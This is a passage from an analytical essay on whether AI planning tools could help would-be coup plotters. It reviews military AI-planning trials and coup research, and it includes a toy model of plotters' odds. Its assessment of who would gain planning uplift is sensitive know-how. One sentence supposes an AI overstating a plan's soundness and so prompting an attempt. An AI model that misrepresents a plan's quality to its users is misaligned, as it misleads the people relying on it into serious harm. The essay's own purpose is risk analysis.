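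Courses may also change what officers believe their job is. Savage and Caverley argue that the idea most likely to stick is that of a professional identity separate from the government of the day. This would help to explain the results of Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, who examined 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, an American school for Latin American soldiers. Counterinsurgency courses, which direct soldiers' attention to enemies at home, increased the military's political influence. Training in conventional warfare strengthened civilian control. If general military competence were the danger, conventional training should have been risky too. (They measured political influence, which is broader than coups.)

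In *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin used quasi-random variation in where commanders from the same school served. These commanders eroded democratic institutions and carried out more operations against civilians, but did no better against armed groups. The school seems to have changed how its graduates used their power more than how well they ran operations.

There is still a reasonable case that a lack of planning skill limits coups. Savage and Caverley cite Bruce Farcau's observation that coups often look like chaotic improvisations, won by the side that "simply made the fewest blunders". They infer that in a badly run army even a small gain in competence could make a big difference. If that's right, an AI planner would only have to catch ordinary mistakes, such as the failure to prepare for an early start that hurt the Turkish plotters in 2016.

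A coup attempt in the Gambia failed even though its leader could plan. Lieutenant Colonel Lamin Sanneh earned a master's degree in strategic security studies through an American program, then commanded the personal guard of the dictator Yahya Jammeh. After Jammeh purged him, Sanneh fled to the United States and assembled a small group of Gambian exiles. He wrote a six-page strategy for the coup, full of Pentagon vocabulary, including "centers of gravity," a term Brazilian officers later used on WhatsApp. American officials learned of the plot in 2014 and took steps to let Senegal intercept the plotters on their way. Sanneh knew Jammeh's guard from the inside, but he had few people, and the plot had already leaked.

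### Manuals and staff officers

Coup manuals have been on sale for decades. Coups became rarer after one of them, Luttwak's handbook, came out, which would be surprising if plotters had mainly lacked instructions.

This is fairly good evidence that general advice isn't scarce, but weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system, unlike a handbook, can at least attempt to say what to do about one particular brigade from what the user tells it.

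Trained planners aren't scarce. About 97% of the countries in Böhmelt and colleagues' sample have had a military academy at some point, and most armies have officers whose job is to write plans. Such officers lead many factional coups, most of which fail. According to the Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups*, members of an elite special-forces unit tried to overthrow the government of Benin in December 2025 and failed, though they presumably knew how to plan an operation.

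Plotters can lack a planner even in an army full of good ones. They need someone who is both competent and willing, and asking the wrong officer could send them all to prison. So the real shortage may be of planners they can safely approach. An AI system could help with that even in an army whose officers are well trained.

### The coups nobody tried

Success rates count only the coups that were attempted, so they could hide a shortage of planners. If groups without a planner usually give up early, the attempts that go ahead will be those with a passable plan, and they will fail for other reasons, such as disobedience or an informer. The failures in Brazil and Spain fit this pattern, but they would look the same whether a shortage of planners was preventing many other coups or none.

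Standard datasets leave out many coup plots that never became attempts. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, searched memoirs, regional newspapers, specialist histories and declassified British and American files for coups in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968. To avoid copying earlier omissions, they compiled their own list before looking at any existing dataset. They found 13 successful coups, 9 failed ones and 40 plots or rumors. Two standard datasets that try to record plots each listed 6 plots for the same countries and years.

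The 40 known plots in these three countries amount to nearly two for every attempt, whereas the Cline Center's worldwide registry has about one conspiracy for every three attempts. Three countries are too few to give a reliable global ratio, and some of the 40 may be rumors that a government invented. But the search could only find plots that someone discovered or later admitted to, so it would have missed officers who privately agreed to remove the president and then gave up because none of them knew how.

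Saudi Arabia shows how misleading the standard lists can be. Neither dataset recorded any coup activity there in those twenty years, but Ben Hammou and colleagues found nine plots. One, in 1955, involved officers who had trained in Egypt and intended to replace the monarchy with a republic. After another, in 1962, King Saud grounded the whole air force and had the batteries removed from the royal guard's tanks. At least some of these plots failed because the authorities discovered them, not because the conspirators lacked a plan.

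Zhu Qi's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024) treats coup attempts as self-selected and models the decision to try along with the outcome, which lets it use information about countries where nobody tried. Statistical corrections like this still can't show the effect of planning skill, because no dataset records whether a group of unhappy officers had a planner.

Savage and Caverley's figures are more useful here than most because they include years without a coup. The higher rate of attempts after training could mean that a lack of skill had been holding some plotters back, or that training gave them friends, prestige and a good chance of a pardon.

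The model can show how a better plan might lead to coup attempts that would not otherwise happen. Suppose some captains will act only if they think they have at least a 0.1 chance of success. They have the same chances as the colonels in the earlier example, except that their plan has only a 0.3 chance of being sound. S is then about 0.06, so they do not act. An AI planner that raised the chance of a sound plan to 0.95 would bring S to 0.20, and they would act. Because the captains decide based on their own estimate, an AI system that overstated how good their plan was could also lead them to act, without improving their chance of success.

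Good advice can also deter coups. Quinlivan thought that technical education made officers more aware of the military risks of a coup, and that some Middle Eastern rulers benefited from this. A competent, truthful AI planner would discourage many of its users.

### Who would gain most

Civilians rarely lead coups, although they have the least military knowledge and so might seem to have the most to gain from help with planning. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 and found that senior officers were the largest group, junior and middle-ranking soldiers led a substantial share, and civilians led only a small number. Civilians are more important as supporters. According to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*, virtually every successful coup of the past two decades had some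 backing from outside the military. These supporters contribute crowds, money or legitimacy, which rarely requires an operations order.

The table applies the model to three kinds of plotter, using invented values. A 0.8 chance that the plan is sound represents the work of a competent staff officer, and 0.95 represents a better plan than most human staffs could produce.

| Plotters | Secrecy | Obedience | Waverers joining | Their own plan | S with their own plan | S with a 0.8 plan | S with a 0.95 plan |
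|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Junior soldiers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| A leader in office | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 46% | 46% | 55% |

Civilians' chances of success increase most in proportion but stay tiny because hardly any soldiers will obey them. The leader has the smallest proportional gain, but it amounts to nine percentage points, more than for either of the other groups, because a sound plan helps most when someone already has everything else. This would apply to a self-coup, in which the leader can do much of the preparation openly.

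A leader who already has a good staff gains from an AI system only if it plans better than they do. A system that only matches a competent staff officer still doubles the junior soldiers' chances. Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, but it is considering superhuman planners. Less capable systems are more likely to benefit junior soldiers, and discontented captains far outnumber presidents.

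Under the table's invented figures, junior soldiers with the best plan would still fail more than nine times in ten. Ben Hammou and colleagues note that even failed coups have led to large purges and mass reprisals.

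## How AI has performed in military planning trials

An AI system would help inexperienced plotters only if it could do staff work about as well as a competent officer. Since at least 2024, armed forces have been testing whether AI can do this for ordinary operations, such as crossing a river or defending ground. The results look contradictory. In one Air Force experiment, the best AI tool's plans were about twice as likely to be workable as those of its human competitors. Yet an Army brigade that used AI throughout its staff chose not to use it to write the plan itself.

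### From doctrine to a checked plan

Most of the Army's trials use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Officers give the model extracts from military doctrine and written descriptions of the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side, and it writes one or more courses of action. An officer reads these or runs them in a simulator, then asks for changes. The model doesn't need retraining for each new mission because it works from the material officers provide.

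The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT is an early example. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and gave it a short list of standard maneuvers and tasks from Army doctrine. An officer enters the mission, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit. Within seconds, COA-GPT offers courses of action, each with a name, a summary, a sketch map and one command for every friendly unit. The officer picks one and asks for changes in plain English.

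The two researchers tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each loss or retreat. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4% below that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. Even without human help, COA-GPT did better on average than earlier AI systems that learned by trial and error, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to master the scenario.

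COA-GPT scored within 3.4% of the expert, but its best scores came after human feedback. One of the two standard corrections told it how to divide the force and what each part should head for, which is much of the plan. The enemy was also very passive. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, so the game did not test how a plan would fare against an opponent trying to defeat it.

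COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the expert or the earlier systems did. The plan may not have been the cause, because COA-GPT gave its orders only once, at the start, while the others could adjust theirs throughout the battle.

COA-GPT was part of the Army's largest experiment of its kind, held at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that soldiers can now show COA-GPT what they want by drawing on a shared map, and that researchers can swap its components without rebuilding it. The article was published during the experiment and gives no scores, so the available figures are still those from 2024, which describe a language model that is now about three years old.

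### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force has run a series of short experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build tools for one narrow part of battle management, the work of assigning aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. The Air Force then compares crews using the tools with crews without them. The Air Force says that in the first sprint, in 2025, crews with the tools planned seven times faster and made no more mistakes.

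In DASH-2, later that summer, AI tools and human staff planned strikes on a list of targets, using only the aircraft and weapons the organizers provided. The AI tools generated 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, a difference in rate of about 400 times, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, said that some of the AI's plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, and subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones because they take more expertise to recognize.

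The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable. It reports that the software was as accurate as humans, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude's remarks don't necessarily contradict this, since people in a hurry also produce plans that don't work. The teams had only two weeks to build their tools, so some of the errors were probably easy to fix.

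Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the solutions to each problem would fail, and somebody would have to identify them. Nobody needs 300 options, but the example shows why writing solutions 400 times faster doesn't make the whole job 400 times faster.

The DASH-3 trial in September 2025 produced the most impressive figures. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

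Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution about the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets on the performance of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered some of this material, while the software retained it. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could process them.

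The headline comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and the best human crew may have done much better than 48%. The organizers had to add weather effects by hand because their simulation couldn't fully include them.

DASH-3 is still good evidence that when the relevant facts fit into 20 well-organized pages, software can apply all of them at once and people under pressure often can't.

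The Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan has 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. A tool that got each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole plan right about two times in three, unless someone caught its mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH linked tools from different companies. One suggested what could be done about a target, another matched capabilities to that action, and a third built courses of action around the match. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six. This is one officer's impression, and during that week the team had practiced and the developers had kept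 improving the software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but the early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026 and again asked teams for tools that recommend actions and quickly generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The scenarios were harder this time. Henley's article of the same title describes rules of engagement that changed partway through and a move toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems are closer to what a commander faces, but Henley doesn't report what share of the plans were workable. That figure would also be harder to interpret, because experts may disagree about whether an answer to an ambiguous problem is good.

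### Wargames at the staff colleges

A wargame tests planned moves against an opponent's likely responses. At the Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas, 32 officers spent three days writing courses of action for a large campaign in the Pacific, then tried them out on 12 November 2025 in a wargame with an AI umpire. Each turn, the officers entered what their units were doing and where, and the AI returned about a thousand words on losses, positions, supplies and new intelligence.

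Two groups of officers using AI completed a combined nine turns of a wargame in under three hours. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that teams working by hand at the same time finished no more than two turns each. It may be fairer to compare the nine turns with the combined output of two ordinary teams, which would be up to four. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, compares them instead with the two turns that a dice-based wargame usually completes in a day. By any of these comparisons, AI made the wargame at least twice as fast.

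Extra turns are useful only if the outcomes are believable, and the officers kept having to correct them. The AI underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and its estimates of losses were sometimes too optimistic. When the record of the game grew longer than the model could handle, the officers had to restate the situation. The software also ran hundreds of random variations within each turn, but these would mostly repeat an error like the missile underestimate, even though Small Wars Journal counts nine turns as the equivalent of 900 because of them.

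In the sixth turn, the AI pointed out a fuel shortage at a staging base before the officers planning supplies noticed it. A shortage like this can easily make a plan fail, and tracking fuel consumption across a whole theater is tedious work that suits a computer.

The Small Wars Journal article also says that senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, and that the AI-assisted officers identified 40% more risks and alternatives than the others. The instructors and students who built and ran the system wrote the article, and they want the Army to make such wargames standard. They don't say whether the observers knew which plans had involved AI.

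A second wargame at the college, using a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, showed how much the results can depend on the wording of a request. For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly action in detail, and the results kept favoring the friendly side. For the second, they gave one copy of the model a detailed request and another only the main effort and key tasks. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that the staff considered the results from the shorter request much more realistic. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that planners who describe their own side's actions at length may get back an overly favorable forecast. Such a forecast could tempt weak plotters into an attempt they would otherwise have abandoned.

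In one turn of that game, a friendly battalion of three companies fought an enemy force of more than five. The AI estimated that the battalion would end the turn at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this was far too optimistic, until they found that the AI had assumed fully effective air and artillery support where they had assumed weak support. When they reran the turn with weaker support, the battalion's strength fell to between 55% and 70%. The staff concluded that the AI's logic had been sound. Its estimate had also exposed an assumption that the officers had never stated. The reruns show that the AI applied its reference tables consistently, but they don't show whether the tables would match a real battle.

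The staff colleges also offer some evidence on how AI helps people work outside their own field. In a two-week exercise, 61 students acted as the staff of a division, and a single medical service officer played the corps headquarters above them. The officer was no expert in targeting or intelligence collection, but used AI to keep the whole staff supplied with intelligence updates, damage reports and guidance. Summaries averaged 20 pages, having rarely exceeded three in earlier years, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), which also warns that AI can produce long but shallow products.

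The medical officer's work is a striking case of a non-specialist doing a specialist's job, but the documents only had to be plausible enough to train other people. Mistakes in them would not have led to losses against a real enemy.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in 2024 and 2025. Students used a language model most in the early stages, when they were working out what the mission required, and when working outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when assigned to plan supplies or information work. Students assigned to their own fields often found that it told them what they already knew, and many simply asked the person next to them. These findings come from surveys and usage records, so they show where officers found AI helpful but not whether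 it improved their plans. They fit the idea that AI is better at bringing novices to basic competence than at improving experts.

### A brigade that made its own plan

In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. This setting was tougher than a video game or a classroom because the brigade's opponents were people trying to win.

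The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, was pleased with how much AI sped up the orders. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, Bell said the brigade could send out a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, less than half an hour after hearing from its division. Battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead, which gave them time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and their defense held.

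Three of the brigade's planners describe the process in an article for the Modern War Institute. The lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through the operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed the talk. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The staff produced three brigade orders in about 23 hours each, which the planners consider much faster than most brigades manage. No similar brigade fought the same battle without AI, so the size of the gain is their estimate.

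The brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", while the planners say that deciding where to concentrate forces and how much risk to accept is the commander's responsibility. Their plans officer never asked the AI for a course of action, so the exercise couldn't show whether it would have produced a good one. Bell's opinion may be based on the year the brigade had already spent working with these tools.

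In the work that AI did, the planners found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement) and map references that sounded right but were not in the original order. Some calculated travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The errors were written in polished, confident prose. The section chiefs caught the errors because they trusted nothing they had not checked, a habit the planners attributed to training and discipline.

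A group with no experienced officers would have fewer people who could do that checking. AI may therefore give novices more new material than it gives experts, but novices may also be less able to spot its errors.

### Why the results differ

The trials gave AI different jobs and judged it in different ways.

| Trial | What the AI did | What it worked from | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
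| COA-GPT, 2024 | Gave each unit one command | A complete list of both sides' units and positions | The score in a video game |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | A given set of targets, aircraft and weapons | The Air Force |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Generated courses of action | About 20 pages of briefing material | The Air Force |
| Staff college, November 2025 | Umpired plans that officers had written | The scenario, doctrine and tables of probabilities | The officers and instructors involved |
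| 101st Airborne, April 2026 | Drafted orders from officers' ideas | Orders from above and a recorded talk | Section chiefs, then a live opponent |

How the task was structured probably explains most of the difference. AI did best where the organizers had already reduced the problem to a list of known units, weapons and targets. COA-GPT was also given the exact location of every enemy unit. The brigade's planners had to define the problem before anyone could list its parts, and they did that work themselves.

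The systems were also of different kinds. The teams in the Air Force sprints built each tool for one function, and a tool that produces 300 solutions per problem is probably searching through combinations, which computers have long been good at. The brigade used general language models adapted to military doctrine, and such models are known to be weak at spatial reasoning. The staff college had to lay a labeled grid over its map so that the AI could keep track of where things were. For *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues tailored Palantir's commercial AI platform to write battalion plans and tested it on scenarios by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent and it handled graphics poorly. Bell could therefore be right about language models, and the DASH-3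 results could still hold.

Some of the judges had an interest in the outcome. The Air Force was evaluating its own program, and the staff college's instructors and students were evaluating a system they had built. Even from a neutral judge, "viable" means only that a plan could work, and such a plan might still fail against a clever enemy. The brigade, whose soldiers had to carry out the plan against a live opponent, was the most reluctant to let AI write it.

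The age of the model matters too. COA-GPT's published scores come from a late 2023 model. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game at the Army War College in which a flawed plan from GPT-4o, also an older model, misled the team. Newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes. But the brigade was still finding invented map references in April 2026, so better models had not removed the need for checking by then.

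### Planners that check their plans

One response to bad plans is to have software test them before anyone sees them. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several AI agents, programs that each do part of a larger task. One explores routes, another assesses the situation, and a third combines their work into a plan for all the units. A fourth checks the plan against fixed limits such as weapon ranges and ammunition, and any parts that fail go back for revision.

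The system then tests the plan in a simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important units are heading and moves to stop them. This addresses the main weakness of the COA-GPT test, in which the enemy hardly reacted. The system increased mission success by 19.4% and cut the cost of operations by 41.7% compared with asking a language model for a whole plan in one step. The predictive opponent was about a third more effective at suppressing the planned attacks than a conventional rule-based one.

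The comparison is with a simpler AI planner, not human officers, so it doesn't show how good the plans are in absolute terms. It does suggest that an AI system's first draft is a poor guide to what AI can do with several attempts and a way to test them. A checking program might well have caught the wrong sensors in DASH-2.

The program can only apply the rules and facts people give it. It can reject a plan that sends a vehicle farther than its fuel allows, but if the fuel figure is wrong, it can approve an impossible plan.

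### How quickly the models are improving

AI has improved a great deal since most of these trials. METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is based on how long skilled people take, and the tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released around the time of the staff college's wargame, was 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *47*, 2026).

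METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It finds that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Otelo de Carvalho took three weeks to write the plan for Portugal's 1974 coup, which would be about 120 hours if he had worked on it full time. At METR's rate of doubling, AI would reach tasks of that length within about eight months. That assumes the trend continues and applies to staff work as well as software, and neither is certain. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a plan that its users can try only once, whereas a programmer can rerun code that fails.

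Planning could lag behind programming because, as Davidson said, a computer can't easily check whether a plan was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. However, METR reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A simulator with a capable opponent could also supply some of the missing feedback, at least for problems of movement, supply and firepower.

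Classified military AI may be better than the systems in public trials. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that many countries are developing such systems, but that secrecy has kept public evidence on complete ones scarce. But classified systems would be much harder for a few discontented captains to use than a commercial chatbot.

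The Air Force wants to use AI agents to represent every entity in a wargame, on both sides. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that its wargames still leave out the fog of war and that nobody really knows how to incorporate it, even for one's own side. He suggested that AI imitations of individual commanders might help (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

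## Why results from staff exercises may not carry over to a secret plot

In most trials of AI planning tools, the planners had a reliable list of their own forces, which plotters seldom have. The information that military exercises hide from players is mostly about the enemy. War Room (2026) describes a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which students at the US Army War College see a map showing their own forces and only those opposing forces they would realistically have identified. Officers planning a coup may know the government well because they work for it, but they can't be sure which of their own units will turn up.

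### What plotters have to do without

A staff agrees on a lot before it starts a wargame. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a staff needs the commander's guidance, criteria for judging the results, and intelligence products before it tests a plan against a thinking adversary. Players can question the plan openly, and afterwards discuss what went wrong and try again.

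Units also rehearse. Fawley (2025), in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, reports that one American regiment holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year so that all commanders and staff officers understand the operation and their part in it. The regiment considers the rehearsal the most important part of preparing an operation and relies on it to make up for rushed or incomplete orders. Conspirators who brought all their commanders together that often would probably be discovered.

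| Condition | Staff exercise | Secret plot | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces | The organizers list them, and they obey | Some may refuse or change sides | Any planner |
| Rules | Instructors set the turns and control the game | Nobody enforces any | Any planner |
| Information | The whole staff shares the same maps and reports | Each member knows a part, and much of it is hearsay | Any planner, but AI more, because it depends on what people tell it |
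| Discussion | Anyone can object | Few people know enough to object | Any planner, but AI more, because fewer people check its work |
| Rehearsal | Routine | Likely to expose the plot | Any planner, especially if others must carry out the plan |
| Feedback | Players see the result and can play again | One attempt | Any planner, but AI more, because developers train it on many scored attempts |

Uncertain loyalties spoil a plan whether a person or an AI wrote it, so if AI plans work less well in a plot than in an exercise, that isn't necessarily a weakness of AI. AI might even have one advantage in a conspiracy, because conspirators are under a great deal of pressure, and in the Air Force's trials people under pressure forgot facts that the software retained.

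### Knowledge that stays in people's heads

AI is at a particular disadvantage when a task depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by practice and can't fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins (2013), in *Tacit and explicit knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds. People could put relational tacit knowledge into words with effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as how to ride that bicycle in traffic.

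An AI planner can do without somatic knowledge, since soldiers carry out physical tasks such as driving. Lacking the other two kinds would be a greater handicap. A colonel may know from years of working together that a certain general agrees with everybody and then does nothing. That is relational knowledge, and the colonel could pass it on if it came to mind. It would be much harder to explain how officers in that army express discontent, and how to tell when a complaint doesn't signal anything more serious.

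Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from the early days of one type of gas laser. Scientists working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to copy the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above an electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but they could copy the arrangement without knowing that.

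Collins and Thorne think language models are in a similar position to the scientists with the diagram. The models learn from written text, but experts form many of their judgments by talking in small, closed groups, and AI systems don't take part in those conversations. When Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists why they would ignore a professionally written paper from the fringe of their field, most of their reasons rested on this kind of unwritten knowledge. Conspirators also talk in small, closed groups, and they have stronger reasons than physicists to write little down.

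Collins and Thorne also doubt that language models have become better at reasoning, which is hard to maintain in late 2026. Their argument about access doesn't depend on that doubt, because a model that reasons better still hasn't heard the group's conversation. But a human planner from outside the group hasn't heard it either. Models are also becoming able to follow speech, and Collins and Thorne accept that one placed among experts might pick up some of what they know, though they think it would need something like an apprenticeship rather than haphazard listening.

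### Recognizing a situation

Experienced commanders often plan differently from how the trials assumed. In *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008), the psychologist Gary Klein describes interviews with fire commanders about difficult recent incidents. The commanders had usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare a couple. They matched the fire to patterns learned from earlier fires, which brought a typical response to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, they went ahead. If it almost worked, they adapted it or moved on to a less typical response.

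Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making, and found that it generally accounted for 80% to 90% of the fire commanders' decisions. That figure comes from firefighters rather than soldiers planning days ahead, but researchers who studied Army small-unit leaders and Navy commanders reached similar conclusions. In a planning method based on Klein's model, the commander starts from one favored plan and the staff tests it. This method has since become the basis of tactical decision making in the Swedish armed forces.

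If an experienced commander's first idea is usually good enough, a tool that produces hundreds of options adds little to it.

Hardly any officers are experienced at coups. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that people develop reliable intuitions only when a situation offers dependable cues and they have practiced enough, with feedback, to learn them. Burning buildings probably give signs before they collapse, and a fire commander sees many fires. A review they cite found that experienced intelligence analysts and personnel selectors performed poorly.

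As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his certainty persisted. Judging which officers will join a coup is probably at least as hard, and plotters get feedback only once.

An officer who is expert at moving a battalion can still have little practice at predicting whom it will follow. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in most professions. It narrows the gap between human and AI planners, because neither has practice at making that prediction. Officers who have been through a coup are a partial exception. Otelo de Carvalho, for example, could learn from the failed rising of March 1974 when he planned the one in April.

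### Why armies value planning more than plans

In a 1957 speech, President Dwight Eisenhower repeated a saying he had heard long before in the Army, according to the Eisenhower Library: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." Armies still teach roughly this. The Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* tells officers that planning cannot predict how enemies or civilians will behave, but that what they learn by planning is very valuable. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a U.S. Army guide for large-scale combat, counts a plan as good if it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, even if little goes as planned.

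According to *Planning Effectively*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1997 doctrine, people who plan together learn about the situation and come to expect the same things of one another. When the plan breaks down, they can improvise without getting in each other's way, because they know what everyone is trying to achieve. They also feel more responsible for a plan they helped to make. The Marine Corps holds that someone who receives a finished plan can never understand it as well as the people who wrote it, so ideally the people who carry out a plan should also write it.

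Staff planning requires people to share information openly. Plotters instead tell each participant only what that person's task requires, so they lose much of the shared understanding whether an officer or an AI system writes the plan.

If an AI system wrote the plan, even the plot's leaders might not understand what each unit was for or how the parts depended on one another. When a captain withdrew two companies on the eve of the Portuguese coup, Otelo already knew their purpose and which other parts of the plan depended on them, because he had written most of it. A leader who had received the same 26 sheets from an AI system would have had to work that out under pressure, or ask the system and trust its answer.

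People can do the thinking themselves and leave only the drafting to AI, as a brigade of the 101st Airborne did. Faster drafting gives a lawful unit more time to rehearse, which can increase shared understanding. Plotters could also use the saved time to discuss the plan, but each additional person they included could betray them.

Marine Corps doctrine also suggests why inexperienced plotters would be hard to help. It recommends detailed plans when subordinates lack experience, because they need more guidance, and broad, flexible plans when uncertainty is high. Plotters who turn to AI because they have no experienced officers would face both conditions. An AI system can easily supply detail, but carrying out a flexible plan requires judgment from the people on the spot.

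### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises from July 2025 involving Donovan, a system made by Scale AI. On 18 July, a team on a course for theater army staff was playing a game set in the Pacific, with Donovan running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organizers had discouraged the team from using AI at first. As soon as the organizers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a plan.

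The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, but one still deferred to Donovan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team was slow to make the necessary changes and nearly lost.

Staff who plan with an AI system may trust it too readily because it is automated. They may also be subject to anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later thinking toward it. According to Kahneman and Klein, people affected by anchoring confidently deny it. In a conspiracy, fewer people would be in a position to object, and a doubtful member couldn't safely ask an outsider for a second opinion.

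In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they didn't accept everything it produced. But the scenario and the students' papers didn't mention Taiwan, and neither did Donovan's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said student proposals had left Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

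The exercise suggests that a system working within its users' description of a problem may share their blind spots, which would be a serious fault in an adviser to a few like-minded plotters. Wilcox and Metcalf go further and conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about a problem that has no precedent. The exercise doesn't support that claim, because Taiwan is a familiar subject in discussions of China and the students missed it too. Wilcox and Metcalf also don't report that anyone asked Donovan what the group had overlooked.

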